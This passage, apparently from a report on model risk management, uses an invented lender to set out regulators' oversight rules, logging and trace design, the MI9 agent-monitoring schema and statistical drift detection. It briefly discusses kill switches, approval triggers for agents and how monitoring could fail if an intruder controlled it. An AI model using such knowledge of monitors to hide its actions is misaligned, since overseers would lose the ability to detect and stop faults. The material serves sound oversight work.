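All of these reports go to someone outside the firm. To prevent future errors, a signal has to reach someone inside it, and the newer texts are vaguer about this. The Federal Reserve says that an effective monitoring plan may include procedures for responding to problems, but does not name anyone who should be told of them. Under the Reserve Bank of India draft, when a model's risk exceeded what the board had agreed to accept, the firm was to take timely action and report to the board's risk committee, which is a slow way to handle an urgent warning. The draft set no deadline for that report, though it required validation reports to reach the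 committee or its delegate within three months.

A firm also needs to decide which results should trigger a warning. The Financial Stability Board recommends thresholds that distinguish between acceptable performance, results that need investigation and results that indicate a significant problem. It prefers firms to set these thresholds before seeing the outputs, as the invented lender would with its 3% limit, but accepts that this is harder with agents.

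Customers can supply signals too. The Financial Stability Board includes "contestability" among its forms of human oversight, meaning that people can appeal against an AI system's output. Appeals would give the lender information about refused applicants, for whom it otherwise has no outcome labels. The sample would be biased, since many wrongly refused people would never appeal, but a sudden rise in successful appeals would be worth investigating.

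### Authority to restrict or stop a model

American bank regulators have long relied on what they call effective challenge. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes, at every stage from development to monitoring in use. The experts need the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence to effect any change".

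SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that SR 26-2 replaced, had a similar definition but said that influence came from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and support from senior management. It also said that control staff should have the "authority to restrict the use of models" and should monitor any limits on that use. The corresponding part of SR 26-2, on roles and responsibilities, calls for clear accountability and attention to conflicts of interest but does not repeat the sentence about authority to restrict.

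At the invented lender, a risk officer could use the 2011 wording to tell the head of lending that supervisors expected control staff to be able to limit the credit model. Under the 2026 wording, the officer could say only that supervisors expected challengers to have influence. That might be enough for an officer whom the chief executive trusts, but one whom the head of lending can ignore would have lost a useful argument.

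SR 26-2 does provide for limits on a model's use, for example when a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it. When a model in use no longer performs as expected, the bank may adjust it, correct its outputs or rebuild it, depending on its policy. The regulators argue that practices suited to one bank may be ineffective at another, and that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and not on how a bank organises its risk function. The second argument is reasonable for validation, which is mainly analysis. It is less convincing for stopping a model, because even a rigorous analyst can't do that without authority and access. The new guidance doesn't prevent a bank from keeping the authority it granted under the old guidance.

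The AI Act comes closer to requiring both parts of a right to intervene, the technical means and the recognised authority. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse an output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

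The Act still leaves the deployer considerable discretion. Overseers need these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and the Act does not define how much authority is necessary. The deployer must suspend a system that presents a risk, so someone at the lender must be able to do this, though the Act does not require that person to belong to the risk function. The lender might regard its duty as met if each loan officer could override individual refusals, even if nobody could suspend the model when its error rate doubled, but that reading would fit poorly with the duty to suspend.

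In its draft guidance, the Reserve Bank of India asked for mechanisms to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, "including kill-switch arrangements". For all models, it listed restricting a model's use or retiring it among the possible responses to excessive risk. It also said that overseers should be able to challenge, override or escalate, and that firms should account for decision fatigue and people's tendency to rely too heavily on a model. After consultation, the bank declined to set uniform standards for kill switches or human oversight, Mint reports. In its final guidance, it still asks for human oversight of AI that generates content or acts on its own, according to Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*.

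The Financial Stability Board says that oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The legal texts largely omit incentive, which corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. The Board suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and assigning people to monitor a model who did not help to build it. It also advises firms to check for reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends.

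Its description of a kill switch includes gradually transferring work from the system to people, as well as turning the system off. Firms can also confine a model to lower-risk uses until they have dealt with a concern. At the lender, the risk officer could let the credit model keep handling small loans while staff decided the large ones. Such partial measures may be easier to use early, when the evidence of a fault is still weak and a full shutdown would delay 5,000 applicants a day.

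For agents, the draft recommended boundaries that apply before any harm occurs, such as human approval for payments above a certain value. The Board strengthened this part in the final version. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, it tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. The Board also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason as people do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

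Under NIST's framework, organisations should have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use, and should assign responsibility for using them. Each organisation still has to decide who is responsible and set a numerical threshold for acting.

### Whether arrangements work in practice

A firm could satisfy much of this guidance with well-written documents alone. Two areas of American law address that problem, though neither is specific to AI.

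Prosecutors use the US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* when they decide whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek. They assess whether the company's compliance programme is well designed, has the resources and power to function, and works in practice rather than being a "paper program". The September 2024 version added questions about AI, including whether a company monitors and tests the technology in use and how quickly it can detect and correct decisions that conflict with its values.

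The question about speed is roughly a question about the lender's detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the first valid alarm. But the document does not require any company to have a programme, and it sets no pass mark. Prosecutors apply it after suspected misconduct, so a company that is never investigated may never have to answer its questions. Hindsight may also make a missed warning look more obvious to a prosecutor than it was to the staff who received it.

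The second is the duty that directors of companies incorporated in Delaware owe to the company. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board, and must not then consciously ignore it. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no procedure that required managers to report on it, even though managers had received repeated warnings of contamination.

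The directors pointed out that the company had safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected this argument because none of it showed that the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most important safety risk. The court was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so it took the shareholder's allegations as true and did not find the directors liable.

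*Marchand* supports the view that written procedures are not enough without a route for warnings, but its reach is limited. A shareholder has to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that a board did its job poorly. The duty has mostly concerned breaches of law and threats to safety, not ordinary business mistakes. The court also left the design of the reporting system to the board. If the invented lender were a Delaware company, a quarterly report to its directors on the credit model might well satisfy the duty, even though the faulty model could make about 9,000 extra wrong decisions between reports.

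## What to record about a running model

A quarterly report to a board cannot be more reliable than the records behind it, and a firm can rarely recreate those records afterwards. By the time staff at the hypothetical lender investigate a complaint, a data supplier may have corrected the applicant's income figure and engineers may have replaced the model.

*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on workshops with mainly Swedish companies and public bodies, recommends deciding what to measure before building a system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, accepts that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The lender can allow for both points by starting with a broad record and revising it whenever staff have trouble explaining a fault.

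### Seven kinds of record

A log consists of entries, each about one event. In the ISO/IEC draft, an entry can include the time, the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a label for its severity. The data a risk function needs falls into seven kinds:

| What to record | A question the lender could not answer without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, as they arrived and as the model used them | Did the model refuse this applicant because of a wrong income figure? |
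| Outputs, with scores | Was the refusal a close call? |
| Version of the model, prompt and configuration | Did the errors begin with Tuesday's release? |
| Data retrieved and tools called | Which credit report did the system consult, and how old was it? |
| Human overrides, with reasons | Did the reviewer reverse the decision because the model was wrong or because the applicant sent new documents? |
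| Later outcomes | Do borrowers with an estimated 5% chance of default really default about 5% of the time? |
| Latency (response time) and errors | Did the system fill in a standard value because a supplier failed to answer in time? |

The record should include each input both as it arrived and as the model used it, because code usually changes inputs before they reach the model. If the lender keeps only the figures that the model used, it cannot tell whether a wrong income came from the supplier or from its own conversion code. Jönsson and colleagues want firms to monitor the data and the model together with the service that delivers the model's answers and the application that uses them. A credit model could score an applicant correctly and the letter-writing software could still send a refusal, so the record should include the decision that the applicant received as well as the score.

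The configuration includes settings outside the model, such as the score above which the lender refuses a loan. A small change to a prompt, the text that instructs a language model, can alter the answers as much as a new model would, so engineers need to give each prompt a version number too.

Outcomes arrive late, so some organisations record a substitute. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, describes a registry that monitors AI for medical images across several hospitals. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's report, the registry compares it with the imaging model's prediction, and clinical staff investigate disagreements. The hypothetical lender could use a missed first payment in the same way, months before it knows who will default. But a substitute can be wrong. The language model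 may misread a report, and a borrower may miss the first payment but make the rest.

Latency and errors are the most familiar records in ordinary software, and the least informative about silent failure.

### One disputed loan decision

An applicant complains that the invented lender refused her a loan even though she earns €31,200 a year. The lender's record of the decision, also invented, looks like this:

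| Field | Value | Why the lender keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | D-7F31 | Links this record to every later one about the same decision |
| Time | 12 May 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Places the decision before or after a release or data change |
| Applicant key | A-20954 | Lets authorised staff find her name, which is in another system |
| Income as received | 2,600 | Shows what the supplier sent |
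| Income as the model used it | €2,600 a year | Shows what the lender's code made of it |
| Other inputs | Debts of €4,100; four years in current job | Allow staff to repeat the calculation |
| Data source | Supplier B, format 8 | Identifies other decisions that used the same feed |
| Model version | 14.2, fingerprint 9c1e | Identifies the exact model file |
| Configuration | Version 31: refuse above 8% | Shows the limit in force that day |
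| Score | 11.4% chance of default | Shows how far she was from the limit |
| Decision sent | Refusal | Shows what she was told |
| Latency and errors | 0.3 seconds; no errors | Rules out a failed or delayed data request |

The complaints officer looks up the applicant's key and finds decision D-7F31. An engineer uses the record to find version 14.2 of the model, which the lender has kept. It returns 11.4% again on the stored inputs, so the engineer knows this is the right model. When the engineer changes the income to €31,200, it returns 5.2%, below the 8% limit. The supplier had switched from annual to monthly income, and the lender's code had read €2,600 a month as €2,600 a year.

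A search for D-7F31 also brings up an entry from 14 May, when the decision was in the day's review sample and a reviewer changed the refusal to an approval, giving the reason "wrong input: monthly income". The approval letter never went out. Without the shared identifier, the lender would have had a refusal in one system and an approval in another, with no reliable way to connect them. The engineer can now search for every other refusal that used format 8 of supplier B's data.

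The reviewer's entry adds to the original record without replacing it. If the system had overwritten "refusal" with "approval", the lender would have lost the evidence that its model made a mistake. Recording the reason for the override is just as important, because an entry of only "approved" would not have pointed anyone to the supplier.

Repeating the calculation would not work reliably for a language model, so there the lender would have to rely on the stored output.

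### Showing that nobody has changed the record

People often write version numbers by hand and forget to update them. Nirujan and colleagues describe how, when staff write documentation after development, it drifts away from the system it describes. The fingerprint in the invented record avoids this problem because software computes it from the contents of the model file. It is a short code that changes whenever the file changes. The engineer can compare it with the fingerprint of the model the validators approved.

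Some researchers extend the method to the whole history of a model. In HyCoSS, a system Nirujan and colleagues discuss, software computes fingerprints for the training data, code, settings and finished model. It combines these in stages into a single fingerprint, which it stores on a ledger that several parties share. If anyone later alters one of the files, a newly computed combined fingerprint will no longer match the stored one.

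This makes tampering visible but does not prevent it, and it does not detect a record that was false from the start. The fingerprint for D-7F31 would be valid even though the income was wrong. The lender may not need a shared ledger. It could compute one combined fingerprint for each day's log and send it to internal audit, so that an engineer who altered an old entry would also have to alter the auditors' copy.

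### Personal data in the log

European data protection law lets a firm keep personal data, such as an applicant's income, only for as long as its purposes require. The law still applies when the lender replaces a name with a key such as A-20954, as long as the lender can look up the name. The lender cannot make its logs fully anonymous, because it needs to find an applicant's record when she complains.

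The lender can limit who sees which logged information. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to protect this information in a way that accounts for its users' different purposes. Staff who monitor error rates need inputs and scores but not the applicant key. Complaints officers need the key only for the applicant whose complaint they are handling. Reviewers could choose their reasons from a list and add a short comment where necessary, because they tend to include unnecessary details about illness or divorce when they write free text.

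The lender needs to keep individual records for longer than the six-month legal minimum, but it could delete them and keep only monthly totals once the time for complaints and repayment checks has passed. The totals would still show how the refusal rate had changed. However, if nobody had counted refusals by district, the lender could not check a later suspicion that the model had treated people from one district unfairly.

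Fairness is generally hard to monitor. To find out whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another, a firm must know who belongs to each group, which may mean storing more sensitive data than the model itself uses. Developers seem to log little about fairness. Foalem and colleagues, cited by Nirujan and colleagues, examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. Although the developers had chosen these tools, they mostly logged training results, settings and system performance, and rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups. These were public projects, so banks may do better.

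Tamper resistance can conflict with the duty to delete personal data. If a ledger allows only additions, a firm that writes applicants' incomes to it can't remove them later. A better design keeps personal data in an ordinary database with a deletion date and puts only a combined fingerprint of each day's records on the ledger.

### Keeping monitoring out of the way

Some monitoring checks would keep customers waiting if the system ran them before every answer. A test for drift, for example, may compare recent inputs with thousands of older ones. Engineers therefore separate monitoring from the prediction path, the steps between a request's arrival and the model's answer. The prediction service answers at once and sends a copy of the inputs and output to a queue. Other programs read the queue, run the tests and raise alarms.

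Nirujan and colleagues found this arrangement in several of the studies they reviewed. For example, Reda, Taie and Shaheen built a phishing detection system and report that its monitor detected drift within 18 seconds while the system handled 2,300 requests a second and answered each in about 50 milliseconds. These figures suggest that monitoring doesn't have to slow a busy service, though they come from the system's developers and cover only one application.

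The invented lender makes one decision every 17 seconds, so it has time for slower checks. It would still benefit from running the monitor separately, because a crash in the monitoring software would not stop it from lending. But a monitor that reads copies cannot block the decision it checks. To block certain decisions, such as loans above €50,000 that no human has approved, the lender has to put the check on the prediction path.

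The queue can also lose entries when it is full or a server fails. The lender could save the basic record on the prediction path, which takes a few milliseconds, and leave only the analysis to the separate programs. It would then have to decide what to do when the system can't save a record. It might hold a loan application until the log is working again, whereas a shop would probably go on ranking its products. The ISO/IEC draft leaves this choice to firms, but it requires the system's technical documentation to specify how such failures are handled, for example when the log runs out of memory.

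### What is lost when records are sampled

Logging costs money, so some firms keep only a sample of their records. If each of the invented lender's records takes up five kilobytes, a day's decisions need 25 megabytes and a year's about nine gigabytes. That would fit on a cheap memory stick, so the lender has little reason to discard any records. But a service handling 2,300 requests a second would produce about a terabyte of records a day at the same size per record.

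If the lender kept only one record in 100, it could still estimate its overall refusal rate, although less precisely. But there would be a 99% chance that it had no record of a given disputed decision. It would also have very few records of small groups. If 20 applicants a day came from one rural district, the lender would keep a record of one of them about every five days.

Reviewers at the lender re-check only a sample of 50 of each day's 5,000 decisions because their time is expensive, but that is no reason to delete the records of the other 4,950.

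Engineers sometimes keep every record with an error and a small share of the rest. This helps them repair crashes, but it can mislead anyone who counts the stored records. If 10 of the lender's 5,000 applications caused a technical error, the true rate would be 0.2%. A log with all 10 errors and 1% of the other records would contain about 60 entries, 17% of them errors. Analysts can correct for this if they know the sampling rule, but they can't recover discarded records. Those would probably include the record of the wrongly refused applicant, because a silent failure produces no error message. A firm that has to sample should at least calculate its totals, such as the daily refusal rate for each model version, before it discards anything.

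### Why an alarm needs context

The lender might first notice the supplier's change of format as a fall in applicants' average income. If supplier B provides data on a tenth of applicants, and the lender's code reads their incomes as one-twelfth of the true figure, the average falls by about 9%. An advertising campaign aimed at students could have the same effect, and so could a recession. The right response would be to repair the data feed in the first case, do nothing in the second and perhaps retrain the model in the third, but the average alone does not show which case applies.

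*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from online retail. A model predicts which customers will stop buying, and its data show a sudden drop in visits by younger customers. The cause might be a marketing campaign for older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a silent change in the data format. To find out which, the engineer on duty has to check the alarm against the campaign calendar, market news, the data pipeline's error logs and a measure of how fresh the data is.

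A risk function therefore needs records of the model's surroundings as well as the model itself. For the invented lender, the most useful record would be a dated list of releases, configuration changes, supplier notices, data delays and marketing campaigns. An analyst who saw the fall in income could check the list and find that supplier B had introduced format 8 that morning.

According to Leest and colleagues, many engineers write monitoring rules from their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, and explain them only in chat messages or personal notes, where others can't find them. When an engineer leaves, the next person receives the alarms without knowing the reasons for them.

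The survey covers 94 studies and classifies contextual information by which part of the system or its environment it concerns, whether it describes a current state, a relationship or a rule, and whether it is written formally or informally. The classification is a useful checklist for a firm deciding what to record, but the survey describes published methods and does not test whether firms with more context find faults sooner.

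Leest and colleagues have since proposed a more formal method, which Nirujan and colleagues summarise. Engineers draw a map of which parts of the system and its environment affect which others. When a measure changes, software uses the map to divide the change among its possible sources. The method could save hours of investigation, but it depends on a correct map, and a lender with 300 models would have to keep 300 maps up to date.

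### Traces for language models and agents

One record per decision suits a credit model, which makes a single calculation. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a reviewer needs to know their order and what led to each. Engineers record the steps as a trace, a set of linked entries called spans. Each span describes one step and gives its start and end times, the identifier of the trace and the identifier of the step that started it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree.

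Suppose the invented lender introduces an agent that checks applicants' incomes. A trace of one run might contain these steps:

- Check the income of applicant A-20954
  - Ask the language model what to do first (prompt version 12)
  - Retrieve documents
    - Search the document store
    - Open two payslips
  - Call supplier B's income service
    - First attempt: no answer
    - Second attempt: 2,600, monthly
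  - Ask the language model for a summary
  - Send the summary to a loan officer, who approves it

If one of the payslips belonged to somebody else, the trace would show the privacy breach even though the summary gave the right income.

Sampling does more damage to records of runs with many steps than to single records. If a system kept each step of a ten-step run with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it would have a one in ten billion chance of keeping the complete run. Firms that sample traces should keep or discard whole runs.

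OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes conventions for generative AI that set common names for the fields in such traces. They cover language model calls, tool use and agents' work. The span for a language model call can include the model that the software requested, the model that answered, and the number of input and output tokens. With common names, a firm can combine traces from different suppliers' software and search them together. The conventions were still developing in 2025, when *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) described the ones for agents as "emerging".

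By default, the conventions leave out the text of prompts and answers, and a firm has to choose to record it. This protects privacy, because the log would otherwise hold everything that applicants had told the lender's agent. It also removes much of the evidence, since the lender's reviewer could see that the agent asked for a summary but not what the summary contained. The lender might store the text separately, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date than the rest of the trace.

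### Models that change behind a stable name

Many firms rent language models from a provider and call them by a name that stays the same when the provider updates the model. Nirujan and colleagues warn that a prompt tested on one version may behave differently after an update. If such an update made the lender's agent start misreading payslips, the lender's own release list would show no change that day.

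This is why it helps to record both the model requested and the model that answered. If the provider reports the exact version with each answer, the lender can see when the version changed. But the lender depends on the provider for that information, and the provider may change other parts of its service, such as safety filters, without changing the model's version.

The lender can check for itself by running the same test every night, such as having the agent read 200 stored payslips with known incomes. If the agent usually reads about 196 correctly and one night reads only 180, something has probably changed, whatever the version field contains. The lender should compare the number of correct answers, not their exact wording.

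Firms that use a language model to grade another model's answers need to test the grader too. Nirujan and colleagues cite evidence that such a grader may grade an answer differently when only the order of the examples in its prompt changes. An update to the grader could therefore look like a fault in the model it grades, or hide a real one.

### The MI9 telemetry schema

MI9 is a proposed system for governing agents as they run, from researchers in the model risk management group at Barclays, a British bank. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary monitoring captures server requests and database calls but misses the changes in an agent's goals and plans that create much of the risk. Their telemetry schema has three types of event:

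- Cognitive events, such as setting a goal, starting a plan or reading from memory.
- Action events, such as calling a tool or requesting access to a system.
- Coordination events, such as sending a message to another agent, starting a subordinate agent or referring a question to a person.

Each event also includes the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policies that apply to it. Calling the telemetry "cognitive" overstates what it can show, because a logged goal is no more reliable than an agent's stated reasoning.

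Small programs called adapters translate events from existing agent software into the schema. How much they can capture depends on the software, since some agent frameworks report many internal steps while others expose mainly actions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents built on closed services may leave blind spots.

To decide how closely to watch an agent, MI9 scores 12 of its capabilities from 0 to 3, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity over time. The total, divided by 36, gives an index between 0 and 1. If the lender's income-checking agent scored 12 points, its index would be 0.33, which would put it in the second of four tiers. MI9 monitors agents in higher tiers more often, so the index also helps to control cost. The index doesn't measure how much money an agent could lose, which MI9 accounts for separately when it selects a response.

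Other parts of MI9 use the events to adjust an agent's permissions, detect drift and check whether the agent's steps follow rules about their order. In one example, an agent calls a bank-transfer tool, and the system reports a violation unless a manager's approval arrives within 60 seconds. The responses range from closer monitoring, to blocking new plans and removing tools, to moving the agent into an isolated environment where its actions have no real effect.

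Such rules need accurate times and a reliable order of events. Events that arrive very late may cause false alarms, although Wang and colleagues claim that they can only cause the system to miss a violation. In their own example, if the manager approved the transfer after 50 seconds and the network delivered the entry after 70, the approval would appear to be missing.

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 invented scenarios, of which 362 contained no attack. It detected 99.8% of violations. OpenTelemetry with a separate program for checking policies detected 94.0%, and LangSmith, a commercial tracing product, detected 68.5% with the same policy program. MI9 blocked 58% of attempted violations, compared with 12% and 2% for the other two systems.

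These results are weak evidence about real agents. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs and calculated the scores. The events followed MI9's own schema, and the two alternatives did not receive the cognitive events, so the test largely confirms that a monitor with more information finds more. The reported rate of false alarms is very low, but it is a share of all detections, so it does not show how often a harmless run would set off an alarm. Wang and colleagues call for testing MI9 in live use and under attack, since an intruder who controlled the monitoring could hide almost anything.

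MI9 is typical of the field in this respect. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes in their 44 studies, but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings or over long periods.

### The draft logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, the standard on AI logging, is likely to matter more to most firms than any research design. National standards bodies voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had just reached the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, dates the international standard 2026 but still labels the European version a final draft. The published text may therefore differ from the 2025 draft.

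The 2025 draft groups the events that should trigger a log entry under three headings: normal operation, which includes software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their results; automated monitoring, which includes signs of attack, bias and drift; and human oversight. Risk determines which events a system has to log, and the provider must explain and justify the criteria in its technical documentation. Under the standard, the invented lender would not have to log income in two forms, but whoever built the credit model would have to justify leaving it out.

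In the ISO/IEC draft, entries about events "should be timestamped", which in a standard is a recommendation; a requirement would use "shall". Logging functions must allow connections between entries to be traced, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A provider could argue that an identifier linking refusals to reviewers' actions fails one of these conditions, though that would be hard to defend for loans.

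A companion text, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), relates logging to the EU AI Act. It went out for comment in May 2026 and includes a section on continually reassessing which events to log. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the framework distinguishes changes within a system, such as its data or performance, from changes in its users or environment. If the EU formally cites a standard of this kind, regulators will presume that systems following it meet the corresponding duties in the Act, which would give providers a strong reason to adopt it.

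Neither standard helps with a tool that the firm doesn't know it is using. If a loan officer at the invented lender pastes an applicant's file into a public chatbot and copies the answer into the decision form, the lender's log will contain what looks like an ordinary human decision. The chatbot will not appear in the inventory of 300 models, and no adapter will report what it did. The lender might discover the chatbot's use through network records, expense claims or a conversation with the officer, and could then block the tool or register it and start collecting telemetry.

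## What a monitor can detect, and how soon

A monitor is a program or person that reduces a model's logged records to a few measures and raises an alarm when one of them moves too far from its usual value. The most useful measure is the error rate, but calculating it requires knowing the right answers. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 academic and industry papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note that right answers are often missing while a model is in use. Engineers therefore track changes in the model's inputs and predictions instead.

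### Changes in the inputs

Banks usually measure input drift with the population stability index. Analysts sort applicants into bands, for example by income or credit score, and compare each band's share of applicants now (a, for actual) with its share when developers built the model (e, for expected):

PSI = the sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no band's term is negative and a fall in one band can't cancel a rise in another. Suppose the hypothetical lender sorts its applicants into three bands:

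| Band | Expected share | Actual share | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Index | | | | | 0.063 |

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender's index is well below 0.1, although its riskiest band has grown from 1,000 applicants a day to 1,500.

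The cut-offs are conventions that nobody derived from the harm a change does or from the odds that it arose by chance. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain that how far chance alone can push the index depends on the number of applicants and bands. With three bands and 5,000 applicants, an unchanged population would give an index above about 0.0012 only one time in 20, so 0.063 is overwhelming evidence of a real change. With 50 applicants, the index would exceed 0.12 just as often, so 0.063 would be very weak evidence, yet the same rule of thumb applies in both cases.

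Replacing the convention with a significance test creates the opposite problem. In one of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would care about so small a shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues also discuss a simpler measure, the largest relative change in any band, which the firm compares with a limit it chooses. For the hypothetical lender, the largest change is 50%, so a limit of 25% would have produced an alarm. However, a few extra applicants in a very small band can also push this measure over the limit.

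Neither measure can show whether a change matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats several recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's file for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though their actual risk hasn't changed.

### Counting errors in a sample

The lender's reviewers measure errors directly by re-checking 50 decisions a day. How soon they can detect a rise from 2% to 4% depends on two choices: how often the lender will accept an alarm when nothing is wrong, and how often it will accept missing a real rise. A common choice is 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard formula then gives the number of decisions to check:

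n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 391

The first term in the brackets sets the alarm line far enough above 2% that, if the true error rate is 2%, the observed rate will cross the line by chance only about 5% of the time. The second keeps the line far enough below 4% that, if the true rate is 4%, the observed rate will cross it 80% of the time. The reviewers would raise an alarm if they found 13 or more wrong decisions among the 391, compared with the eight or so expected at a 2% error rate.

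At 50 checks a day this takes eight days, during which the faulty model makes about 800 extra wrong decisions. The test would still miss one such rise in five. Smaller rises, or a lower risk of missing one, require many more checks:

| Rise in error rate | Chance of missing it | Decisions to check | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 6% | 1 in 5 | 116 | 3 |
| 2% to 4% | 1 in 5 | 391 | 8 |
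| 2% to 4% | 1 in 20 | 764 | 16 |
| 2% to 3% | 1 in 5 | 1,398 | 28 |

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every wrong decision. If they recognised only half, the error rate they measured would rise from 1% to 2%, and they would need 793 checks, or 16 days, to detect the rise.

The lender could shorten the delay by using more reviewers or by choosing its sample better. Leest and colleagues point out that failures often affect a small part of the inputs and do not show up in overall measures. Suppose the extra errors all come from supplier B, which provides data on a tenth of applicants. The error rate for those applicants has then risen from 2% to 22%. If reviewers took one day's 50 decisions entirely from supplier B's applicants, they would expect to find 11 wrong ones instead of one, so they could discover the fault in a day if they thought to check that supplier.

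### Checking every day

Few analysts would wait eight days before looking at the count. Suppose one of them repeats the 5% test every morning on all the decisions checked so far and stops at the first alarm. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If 30 tests used entirely separate data, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 79%. The morning tests share most of their data, so the probability grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100% if the analyst never stops testing. The analyst could compensate by making each test stricter. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) notes that such adjustments make real changes harder to detect.

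CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that allows for continuous checking. The monitor keeps a running score. To watch for a rise from 2% to 4%, it adds ln(0.04/0.02), or 0.693, for every wrong decision and subtracts 0.021 for every right one, since ln(0.96/0.98) is −0.021. If the score falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. An alarm at a score of 4 might come about like this at the invented lender:

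| Day | Wrong decisions among 50 | Change in score | Score at end of day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | +1.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.40 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.32 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 4 | +1.82 | 3.01 |
| 6 | 3 | +1.11 | 4.12 (alarm) |

No single day in the table is alarming, but the score adds up the evidence across days. By a standard approximation, this CUSUM would give a false alarm about once every 200 days and detect a rise to 4% after about eight days on average. It would detect a jump to 10% in less than two days, whereas an analyst who waited for 391 checks would not learn of it until the eighth day.

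A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually give a false alarm, but anytime-valid tests limit the probability of ever giving one, however often anyone checks the results. A simple version works like a fair bet. The monitor starts with €1 of imaginary money, doubles it each time the model makes a wrong decision, and multiplies it by 0.96/0.98 (about 0.98) each time the model makes a right one. While the error rate is 2%, the expected amount stays at €1, because the rare doublings balance the frequent small losses. A gambler who starts a fair game with €1 and cannot borrow has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. If the lender sets its alarm at €20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even over many years.

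That guarantee makes detection slower when a model has been in use for a long time. The bet has the same weights as the CUSUM but never resets, so it loses money throughout a long period of normal operation. If the fault began after six months, recovering the losses and reaching €20 would take about five more months.

More elaborate tests can have the same weakness. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that raises an alarm when the average error since release is almost certainly above an agreed limit. If the lender's error rate rose to 4% after 180 days at 2%, the average since release would take another 180 days to reach 3%. The lender might use an anytime-valid test for the first month after a new release, when a false alarm could halt the launch, and a CUSUM after that.

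Slight changes are hard to detect even with many checks. *Available Guardrails*, a 2026 paper on systems that answer only when their confidence is high enough, reports that within 2,000 checks a monitor detected a 2.5% shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes only 11.3% of the time.

### When the right answer comes late or never

Without reviewers, the lender would have to wait about a year for outcome labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, and says suspicions of money laundering may take years to resolve.

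Early signs can fill some of the gap. In the Hindustan Times, Amit Das and Suryadip Ghoshal, executives at the AI company Think360.ai, suggest looking for several that appear together, such as unexpected changes in approval rates, shifts in scores and growing disagreement between experienced loan officers and the model. The lender could count its officers' overrides on the day they happen. Das and Ghoshal also warn that a model may still separate good borrowers from bad ones while underestimating the risk of both. If a recession doubled every borrower's chance of default, their ranking would not change, and a monitor that checked only the ranking would not detect the problem.

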